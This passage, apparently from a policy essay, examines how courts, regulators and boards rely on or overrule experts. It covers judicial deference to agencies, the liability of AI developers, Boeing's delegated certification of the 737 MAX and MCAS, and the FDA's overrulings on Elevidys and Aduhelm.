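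This case is hard for *Marsh* because Kennedy's new committee members were also the department's "own" experts, in the sense that the department had chosen them. If an agency could replace its advisers and then claim deference for the replacements, the rule would protect any decision an official wanted to make. Stevens's sentence partly addresses this by limiting deference to "qualified" experts, and Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that Murphy criticised the scientific qualifications of most of the new members. But a judge who decides which experts are qualified is no longer deferring to the agency on that point.

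Critics of the ruling reply that the committee only advises, and that no law requires the CDC's director to consult it before changing the schedule. The government also argues in its *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) that the medical groups had no right to challenge the appointments. An appeals court could accept that argument without addressing how to treat scientific advice. According to the government's *Defendants Motion for Oral Arguments* (2026), filed on 14 August, both sides had finished their written arguments and the appeals court had not yet ruled.

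### *Loper Bright* and *Seven County*

Two recent decisions appear to conflict. The first, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), arose because a federal fisheries agency wanted the owners of some herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for the observers who collect data on board. The statute did not clearly say whether the agency could require this. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was permissible. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still learn from the agency's view.

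*Loper Bright* did not change how courts defer to agencies on facts. The majority noted that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, but does not require this for questions of law. At Elk Creek, a judge today would decide what "significant" means, while the Corps would still make the initial finding on whether 0.6 degrees of warming would kill many salmon. Congress can also give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it.

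The line between law and fact is not always clear. Opponents of an agency now have more to gain by describing a technical dispute as a legal one, as the Oregon groups tried to do in 1989.

The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) closed off part of that route for environmental impact statements. The federal board that approves railways had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages on a proposed 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah. The statement did not fully analyse the extra drilling in Utah or refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway might encourage, and an appeals court threw out the board's approval because of that gap. The justices reversed the appeals court, five of them in an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh and three on separate grounds.

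Kavanaugh applied the distinction from *Loper Bright*. Citing *Marsh*, he wrote that the meaning of "detailed" in NEPA is a legal question, but which details a particular statement needs is mostly a factual one. He went further than *Marsh* by saying that judges should defer to an agency's choice of how broadly to study a project as well as to its findings. He added that they need not cancel a project because the study behind it was deficient, unless there is reason to think a fuller study might have changed the agency's decision.

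Lawyers disagree about how new this deference is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or created a new one. The law professor Robert Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, is critical, and his subtitle mocks the idea that sweeping deference had suddenly become a "bedrock principle". The emphasis has clearly shifted from Stevens, who told judges to read the record carefully, to Kavanaugh, who told them not to "micromanage".

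An agency's experts can be right about everything they studied and still have studied too little. If courts also defer to the agency on the scope of the study, a judge will rarely catch that mistake. But Kavanaugh stressed that NEPA requires only a report, and that the railway board had no power over oil wells or refineries. It is far from certain that judges would defer as much under a law that requires a product to be safe.

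### Does any of this protect a private AI developer?

The deference courts give to an agency's experts does not carry over directly to AI developers. The Administrative Procedure Act governs federal agencies, and no equivalent rule requires a judge to accept a company's decision to release a model because its own specialists approved. Courts deferred to the Army Corps of Engineers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly because these agencies knew the subject and partly because Congress had given them the decision. An AI developer may know its subject even better, but it has no public authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

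If a product injures someone, that person can sue for negligence, and families have already sued AI developers, OpenAI among them. The jury then decides whether the company took reasonable care, and its engineers are witnesses like any others. Suppose the quarry's driverless truck hits a visitor who is not wearing a reflective vest. The engineer testifies about his staged crossings, and the mechanic about the dummy's vest. If a federal agency had chosen to believe the engineer, *Marsh* would tell a judge to accept any reasonable choice. In a negligence suit the jury can simply believe the mechanic. (Delaware's company law does let directors rely in good faith on the company's experts, but this protects the directors from claims by shareholders, not the company from the person it injured.)

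The judge first decides which experts the jury may hear. The test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which ended the rule that an expert's methods must be generally accepted. Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of a drug that their mothers took for nausea in pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, covering some 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused such defects. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded all eight because their methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability more broadly, considering whether the theory can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives a wrong answer and whether it is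 generally accepted.

*Daubert* gives company experts no special status, but in practice it has often helped companies. The injured person must prove the case, so excluding that person's experts usually ends it. The two families lost this way in 1995, when the appeals court applied the new test and excluded their experts again, partly because none of them had studied the drug before being hired for a lawsuit. In a suit over an AI system, the developer's staff would have done their research long before anyone sued, while an outside expert might never have had access to the model. Both would struggle to say how often their tests miss a dangerous ability.

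A company may also be held liable even if it did what every other company does. The classic case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Weather warnings had gone out by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. The trial judge thought that tugs customarily carried one. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand doubted that, since only one tug line seemed to supply its boats with them, but he held the owners responsible anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution, and that the courts ultimately decide what care requires.

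Custom still counts as evidence, and it can help or hurt a developer. If most of its competitors run a particular safety test, a company that skipped the test will have to explain why. If none of them run it, *The T. J. Hooper* allows the injured person to argue that they all should have. That argument is easier to make for the radio receivers in that case, which were cheap and obviously worked, than for a test whose value experts dispute.

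A developer could still benefit from judicial deference through a regulator. If Congress required a federal agency to license frontier models, and the agency approved one based on the developer's own tests, opponents would have to show that the approval was arbitrary. The agency would need to examine the evidence and give its own reasons, as the Corps did at Elk Creek. But if its staff could not rerun the tests, the judge would be deferring to an agency that had relied on the developer's judgment.

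## The Boeing 737 MAX: the manufacturer's engineers certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every American airliner before it carries passengers, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking and sign on the agency's behalf. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX under this system on 8 March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within about two years, killing all 346 people on board.

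### Who represents the regulator inside Boeing

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate. Because the MAX was the latest version of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967, Boeing needed only to amend the existing type certificate.

The FAA has been able to delegate certification work since the 1920s, according to its *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). For decades the agency appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers. A 2005 rule let it authorise a whole company instead, which then set up a unit of its own staff to act for the FAA. Boeing received this authority in 2009, and by 2024 its unit had more than 1,000 people. Boeing pays them, but when they perform a delegated task they are legally separate from Boeing and must follow the FAA's policies.

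If Boeing redesigned a bracket that holds a fuel pipe, one engineer would design it, and a colleague from the unit would watch the strength test and decide for the FAA whether the bracket met the rules. FAA staff supervise the unit and audit its work. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the aim was to delegate certification of familiar, low-risk designs so that the FAA could concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety. This works only if somebody tells the FAA which parts are new or critical, and the manufacturer usually knows first.

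### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines pushed it up further, and the control column felt too light as the plane approached a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

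Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare situation, a tight turn at high speed. It acted only when there was both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a strong g-force. It could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

Flight tests then showed that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign of MCAS. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the new version could tilt it by up to 2.5 degrees. Engineers also dropped the g-force condition, since a slow plane near a stall does not produce strong g-forces. MCAS now depended on the angle of attack alone, which it took from one of the plane's two sensors. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in level flight. If the pilots corrected the tilt with the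 switches on their control wheels, MCAS reset and could push again five seconds later.

### What the hazard analysis assumed about pilots

FAA guidance requires failures to be rarer the worse their consequences are. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" failure once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" failure once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophe. A fleet of 400 planes, each flying ten hours a day, could have a major failure every 25 days, a hazardous one every seven years and a catastrophic one every 685 years.

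Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, so the software could rely on one sensor. That rating assumed the pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column and, if the movement continued, cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Federal guidance assumed they would react within four seconds.

Boeing had evidence that its assumption about pilots' reaction times could be too optimistic. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, a result he described as "catastrophic". One pilot's slow reaction doesn't establish how long most pilots would take, but it was a good reason to test more of them. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee also found that Boeing did not reanalyse MCAS's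 possible failures after the redesign.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing's experts had used the simulator to test whether pilots could handle an unwanted tilt of the stabiliser, but had left out the other effects of a broken sensor. In a real flight, the same fault would also shake the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots would have to work out what was wrong while several alarms distracted them.

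Teal told the committee's investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Barrett and colleagues would allow an executive to rely on engineers only if he knew what he was taking on trust. Teal did not know enough about MCAS to identify which of its features he was taking on trust.

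### What the FAA was not told

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training, and Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more.

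A few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Forkner may not have known either. In November 2016 he messaged a colleague that he had just discovered how MCAS behaved at low speed and had therefore misled regulators "unknowingly". Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year.

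The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version, but its certification engineers and the officials who set the training rules did not. Better disclosure by Boeing would not have been enough unless FAA offices also shared the information with each other.

Several of the representatives at Boeing had seen the danger. In 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In June 2016 one became concerned after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's corrections, but colleagues, mainly test pilots, discounted this. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot who fought the software might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". At least four representatives knew about the ten-second reaction. The committee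 found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention the switches they had used.

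The next morning another crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Indonesian diver later died during the recovery.

The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the order did not mention MCAS. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut power to the motor, but the plane was going too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union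 and Canada had done so.

Some of the blame may lie with the airlines. Investigators rejected photographs said to show the Lion Air sensor repair because they showed a different plane, and a whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of faulty repairs. But Boeing's hazard rating had to hold for airlines with ordinary maintenance. Three crews encountered the fault in five months, and only the one with an extra pilot survived.

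### Pressure on the people who signed

In a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The results don't show whether anyone approved something unsafe because of the pressure, and most respondents reported no such pressure. Still, the regulator was relying on these people to disagree with their employer when necessary.

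The committee also described a countdown clock in a MAX conference room and deep cuts to testing hours. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, asked for a meeting about safety concerns there. By his account, he finally got one and told the programme's general manager that the military would have halted production, and the manager replied that the military does not make a profit.

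The FAA was under pressure too. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harsher judgments, such as that Boeing had a "culture of concealment", are more open to dispute than the emails and test results.

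### What the 2024 panel found

Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, and the FAA chose the reviewers, who included specialists from NASA and the FAA itself. Over a year, they read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted more than 250 interviews. The review had already begun when a panel covering an unused door came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024).

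The FAA's expert panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It saw a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other staff understood. Boeing had reorganised its unit in 2021, separating it from the design engineers, and this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a representative through pay or through the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs, meaning sends home without pay. (An outside auditor whom an AI developer hires and pays could face a milder form of the same threat.)

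Many employees did not trust Boeing's reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded those conversations or followed them up. Managers might also have to investigate complaints from within their own chain of command. When the panel asked for measurements showing that Boeing's reforms had improved its unit's delegated work, Boeing had none.

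The panel relied mostly on interviews, and some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also did not test whether the representatives' technical decisions were correct. The FAA still accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The House committee had faulted representatives for not passing on what they knew about MCAS. But the panel found that FAA officials sometimes asked representatives about matters outside their delegated tasks, such as suppliers, and it told the agency to stop. If representatives report everything they see, their colleagues may stop speaking freely to them. Some already hesitated to discuss compliance with one another. But if representatives report only on their assigned tasks, someone else at Boeing must tell the FAA about test results like the pilot's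 ten-second delay in responding to MCAS.

### Repairs since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve a company's appointees to its certification unit and check the assumptions about pilots before delegating certain critical safety assessments. The law also forbids interference with the unit's members and requires large manufacturers to run formal safety management systems. These provisions address what went wrong with MCAS fairly directly, but they still depend on manufacturers recognising what counts as safety-critical.

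The FAA also took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual planes. Its own inspectors issued them for each new 737 MAX from November 2019 and for each new 787, which had production defects, from February 2022. This made it harder for a badly built plane to reach an airline, but it would not have stopped MCAS, because every MAX carried the software that the FAA had approved.

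According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, FAA officials tried in August 2023 to give Boeing back the power to issue final certificates, but the Inspector General found that they had no objective criteria and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. The door-panel accident then halted the effort. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years, and from 29 September Boeing and the FAA issued the final certificates on alternating weeks.

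The FAA (2026) announced on 17 July that Boeing could again issue all of the airworthiness certificates from 20 July. It said that findings about production quality over eight months had been "comparable" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. The two had issued them in alternating weeks, which makes this a better comparison than a before-and-after study, since both inspected planes from the same factories over the same period. But the announcement contains no figures, Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing their findings with its own, and eight months is too short to reveal much about rare defects. The FAA will continue to inspect and audit production. Boeing still cannot approve new versions of the MAX on its own.

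### The case for delegation

No regulator could easily hire enough people to repeat a manufacturer's work. View from the Wing gives rough, unverified figures of 400 certification engineers at the FAA and more than 40,000 engineers of all kinds at Boeing. Even a much larger FAA would have far fewer engineers than Boeing. Boeing's engineers also know the plane better, and aviation authorities around the world delegate for the same reason.

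Defenders of delegation can also point to the FAA's safety record, which the Transportation Department's Inspector General (2021) described as historically "excellent" in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and the Lion Air crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a large American carrier. However, good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record, and company-wide delegation fully replaced the older arrangements only in 2009. The 787, which the FAA certified under the new system in 2011, soon had two battery failures that grounded the fleet, though nobody died.

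AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the same audit found Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the MAX. The House committee sees a plane that complied with the rules and still crashed twice as proof that the system is broken. A defender of the system would reply that the rules lacked a duty to disclose, which Congress has since added. The MCAS evidence supports the defender in one respect, because the people who worried about the single sensor and the repeated activation worked for Boeing. The FAA needed a way to hear from them and engineers with enough time to act on what they heard. There is still reason to doubt that it has enough engineering time. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, describes a later audit that found the agency's oversight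 of 737 and 787 production too weak to identify and resolve problems reliably.

### The boardroom

Boeing's directors were further from MCAS than Teal was. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees, board committees or outside advisers. The director must reasonably believe that the matter is within the adviser's expertise, and the company must have chosen the adviser with reasonable care. A director who relies in good faith on a safety report from qualified engineers is therefore protected even if the report is wrong. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court said that shareholders can defeat this protection by showing, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert or that the problem was too obvious to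 miss.

Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more realistic. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream company, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety, and no board committee was responsible for it. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers had kept the board informed about general operations. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical"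 for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to try to monitor it directly. The court let the shareholders' case go ahead.

Boeing's shareholders sued on the same theory, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss their claims against the directors. On the facts alleged, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, the board did not regularly discuss it, and managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to the directors. She also considered the Lion Air crash a warning that the board ignored. The directors had accepted the managers' assurances that the plane was safe and had treated the crash largely as a problem of publicity and legal liability.

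Those assurances came from people section 141(e) normally lets directors rely on. But the board had no independent way to learn what Boeing's engineers thought, and after 189 deaths it did not start its own inquiry. Zurn was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true, and no court tested them at trial. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers would pay to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with safety experience and to create an ombudsman for the employees who act for the FAA.

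*Marchand* requires directors to make a real effort to hear about safety, but courts applying it don't review whether the directors reached the right decision. In that respect it resembles the professional-judgment standard for hospital doctors. A board that had received and believed monthly reports from the same MAX engineers would probably have escaped liability. Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee in 2019, so shareholders would find it harder to bring the same claim over a later accident. That committee had existed for more than four years when the door panel came off in January 2024.

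## Elevidys and Aduhelm: drug regulators who overruled their own reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans can buy, leaves less to manufacturers than the FAA does. Drug companies run their own trials but must give their data to the FDA, whose staff reanalyse it. The experts whom the FDA's leaders follow or overrule therefore work for the regulator and have no stake in selling the drug.

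### How the FDA decides on a drug

When a company applies to sell a drug, FDA staff first decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A team of doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and manufacturing specialists then examines it. The reviewers in each discipline write their own review and recommend either approval or a "complete response", the agency's term for a rejection that lists what is missing. The FDA can also put questions to an advisory committee of outside specialists, who debate in public and take a nonbinding vote.

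The head of an FDA office or division usually signs the decision on a product, but the director of the responsible centre can take it over. One centre handles most drugs, and another handles vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products. FDA rules require the file to record serious disagreements and how officials resolved them. The agency publishes much of the file after an approval, so anyone can compare the reviewers' objections with the overruling official's reasons.

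The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, normally from well-controlled trials. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval on weaker grounds if the drug changes something measurable, such as a protein level, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

### Elevidys: the first approval

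Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 in 3,300 boys. Those with the disease lack working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and usually stop walking by 12 or 13 and die in their thirties. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a single infusion of engineered viruses carrying a gene for micro-dystrophin, a version of the protein about a third of the natural size.

Study 102, Sarepta's first placebo-controlled trial of Elevidys, enrolled 41 boys aged 4 to 7. The main measure was the North Star assessment, which scores movements such as standing up and climbing a step. Elevidys showed no benefit across the whole group. The 4- and 5-year-olds on Elevidys gained 4.3 points, compared with 1.9 on placebo, but Sarepta had not planned in advance to test that age group separately.

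The FDA's clinical and statistical reviewers did not recommend approving Elevidys. Peter Marks, who ran the centre for biological products, had pushed for an advisory committee meeting after learning that staff leaned towards rejection, according to BioPharma Dive, citing Stat. Families showed the committee videos of boys moving better after treatment, and on 12 May 2023 it voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval. Some of those in favour had doubts about the evidence.

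Marks approved Elevidys on 22 June 2023, but only for 4- and 5-year-olds who could walk. In his *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he agreed with most of the reviewers' analysis, including the lack of benefit at ages 6 and 7. He disagreed about the younger boys, whose scores rose with the amount of micro-dystrophin in their muscles, although he had such data for only eight treated boys. Boys with Duchenne often start to decline at about six, so he thought it plausible that treatment would work better before then, and that boys who waited might miss their chance to benefit.

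His other reason was that the FDA could reasonably "accept less certainty about effectiveness" than usual, because the disease was serious and irreversible and had few treatments. But he thought an ineffective infusion could harm older boys, because antibodies to the virus might prevent them from receiving a better gene therapy later.

### The 2024 override

Sarepta was already running a larger trial, Study 301, to confirm the benefit. It randomly assigned 125 boys aged 4 to 7 to Elevidys or placebo. After a year, the treated boys had gained 2.57 points on the North Star assessment and the placebo group 1.92. If Elevidys had no effect, a trial like this would still produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. Among the 4- and 5-year-olds, the gap was 1.32 points, little more than half the gap in Study 102, and it was not statistically significant.

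Sarepta pointed to other measures. Compared with the placebo group, treated boys improved their times by 0.64 seconds for getting up from the floor, 0.42 seconds for covering ten metres and 0.36 seconds for climbing four stairs.

*BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (Singer and Wang, 2024) recommended rejecting Sarepta's application. The company had not planned how to adjust for testing several measures, so the reviewers could not reliably tell a real effect from luck. (A company that tries 20 unrelated measures on a useless drug has a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.) The reviewers also doubted that such small gains mattered to patients.

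Luck does not easily explain all of the results, though. The simplest correction for multiple tests multiplies each p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the drug does nothing, by the number of tests. If there were ten tests, the p-value for rising from the floor would go from 0.0025 to 0.025, and the one for ten metres from 0.0048 to 0.048, both still under 0.05. But this correction does not account for the failure of the measure that Sarepta had chosen as the main one.

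BioPharma Dive counted three review teams and two top officials who recommended rejecting Elevidys. On 20 June 2024 the FDA nevertheless gave it full approval for Duchenne patients aged 4 or over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not, excluding only patients with certain mutations.

Marks gave his reasons in a second *Center Director Decisional Memo*. He thought the biology was sound, because some people with large deletions in the dystrophin gene have only mild disease. Several of the other measures had improved, and the FDA had accepted two of them as the main measure for other Duchenne drugs. Boys with more micro-dystrophin tended to do better on two of the timed tests, and a blood marker of muscle damage had fallen. He did not expect an infusion that reaches only part of a boy's muscle to fully correct the disease, but he thought even partial correction might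 let the boy keep climbing stairs. He also argued that boys would decline irreversibly while they waited for a better treatment.

Marks compared the gains with published thresholds to show that they were large enough to matter. He gave the improvement in rising speed as 0.4 per second, which probably should have been 0.04, since the confidence interval was 0.02 to 0.07. An improvement of 0.04 would still exceed the threshold of 0.023, but it wouldn't be "well above" it, as he claimed. The improvement over ten metres fell short of its threshold. A reviewer might have caught the error, but Singer and Wang noted that the review team had not reviewed his memo.

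The reviewers also disputed parts of his biological argument and his claim that patients lacked alternatives. They noted that micro-dystrophin lacks some sections of the shortened protein found in a well-known patient with mild disease, and that the FDA had approved two other Duchenne drugs since the first Elevidys decision. They conceded that some boys in the videos had probably benefited, and suggested that the infusion might help an unidentified subgroup.

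The evidence was thinnest for patients who could no longer walk. Sarepta had treated eight of them in a study without a placebo group. Six had lost an average of 3.8 points on a test of arm function, while untreated patients in a separate study had lost 6.3. Marks relied mainly on the micro-dystrophin in their muscles and assumed it would work as it did in younger boys.

### The deaths from liver failure

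Two boys who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, one in March 2025 and the other in June, and Sarepta stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. The FDA (2025) reported that an adult in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy also died of liver failure, 80 days after his infusion. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to halt all shipments, and the company at first refused but agreed within days.

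Shipments of Elevidys for patients who could walk resumed at the end of July, after American and Brazilian authorities concluded that the drug had not caused the death of an 8-year-old boy in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the reversal a "head-scratcher" because the agency had not addressed the three earlier deaths. But none of those three patients could walk, which gave the FDA some reason to treat the groups differently. In November the agency removed the approval for patients who cannot walk and added its most prominent warning to the label. It also ordered a safety study of at least 200 patients, with a final report due in April 2030, according to FDA's *Supplement Approval* (2025).

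The reviewers whom Marks overruled had not predicted the liver failures. They had objected that Elevidys might not work, but they and Marks both considered its safety data acceptable for such a serious disease. The safety database covered 156 patients, none of whom had died, but both sides knew it included only eight who could not walk. With no deaths among eight patients, the true death rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Larger patients also receive more virus because the dose depends on weight, and a 70 kg patient gets more than three times as much as the average boy in Study 301. Whether or not this explains the liver failures, it was a reason to be cautious about assuming that older patients would respond like younger ones.

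A rejection in 2024 would not necessarily have saved both boys. The FDA said its reports of fatal liver failure came from both a clinical trial and ordinary use, and boys could have joined a trial of an unapproved drug. But a trial would have treated fewer boys and monitored them closely. Sarepta is now taking that approach with about 25 patients who cannot walk, adding a drug that suppresses the immune system. It expects results in early 2027 (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026).

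### Aduhelm

Biogen's drug Aduhelm is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two identical large trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted that they would fail. That October, with more data, it announced that one had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose had declined slightly more than those on placebo.

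The FDA's neurology staff favoured approving Aduhelm, and its statisticians opposed it. On 6 November 2020 the agency asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug works. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, because the drug removed amyloid. Three committee members then resigned.

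Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, gave reasons similar to Marks's. Alzheimer's is fatal, the agency had approved no new treatment for it since 2003, and no existing drug attacked its underlying causes. Patients had told the FDA they would accept some uncertainty for earlier access. She thought removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease, and Biogen would have to run another trial to check.

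The FDA's advisory committee on Aduhelm had never voted on whether removing amyloid predicts a benefit, and an FDA official had told it at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in that way. Staff of two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA had spent nine months considering ordinary approval, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and found that the agency had kept poor records of them. They also criticised the FDA for writing a joint briefing document with Biogen for the advisory committee. The original approval covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages.

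Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for Aduhelm. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness, but whether Aduhelm works will probably remain unknown.

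Later research partly supports the FDA's reliance on amyloid. In 2022, lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, though the difference was again under half a point. Aduhelm may still not have been worth taking, because about a third of patients on its high dose developed brain swelling visible on scans.

### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about risk

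Whether a leader should overrule the staff depends on what they disagree about. Let p be the probability that a drug works, B the good it does if it works and H the harm it does if it doesn't, including side effects and the lost chance of another treatment. Approving it does more good than harm on average if

p > H / (B + H)

An official who thinks the benefit of approving a drug that works is three times the harm of approving one that doesn't should approve a drug with more than a 25% chance of working. One who thinks the benefit and harm are equal should require more than 50%. If both put the chance at 40%, the first should approve the drug and the second should not.

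Reviewers are better qualified to estimate p and how often the drug damages the liver. Their training doesn't equip them to judge how much another year of climbing stairs is worth compared with a small risk of death. Patients and families know more about that, and Congress has made the agency's leaders responsible for weighing it. A leader who overrules staff on acceptable risk is therefore doing the job, provided the reasons fit the evidence, as courts also require.

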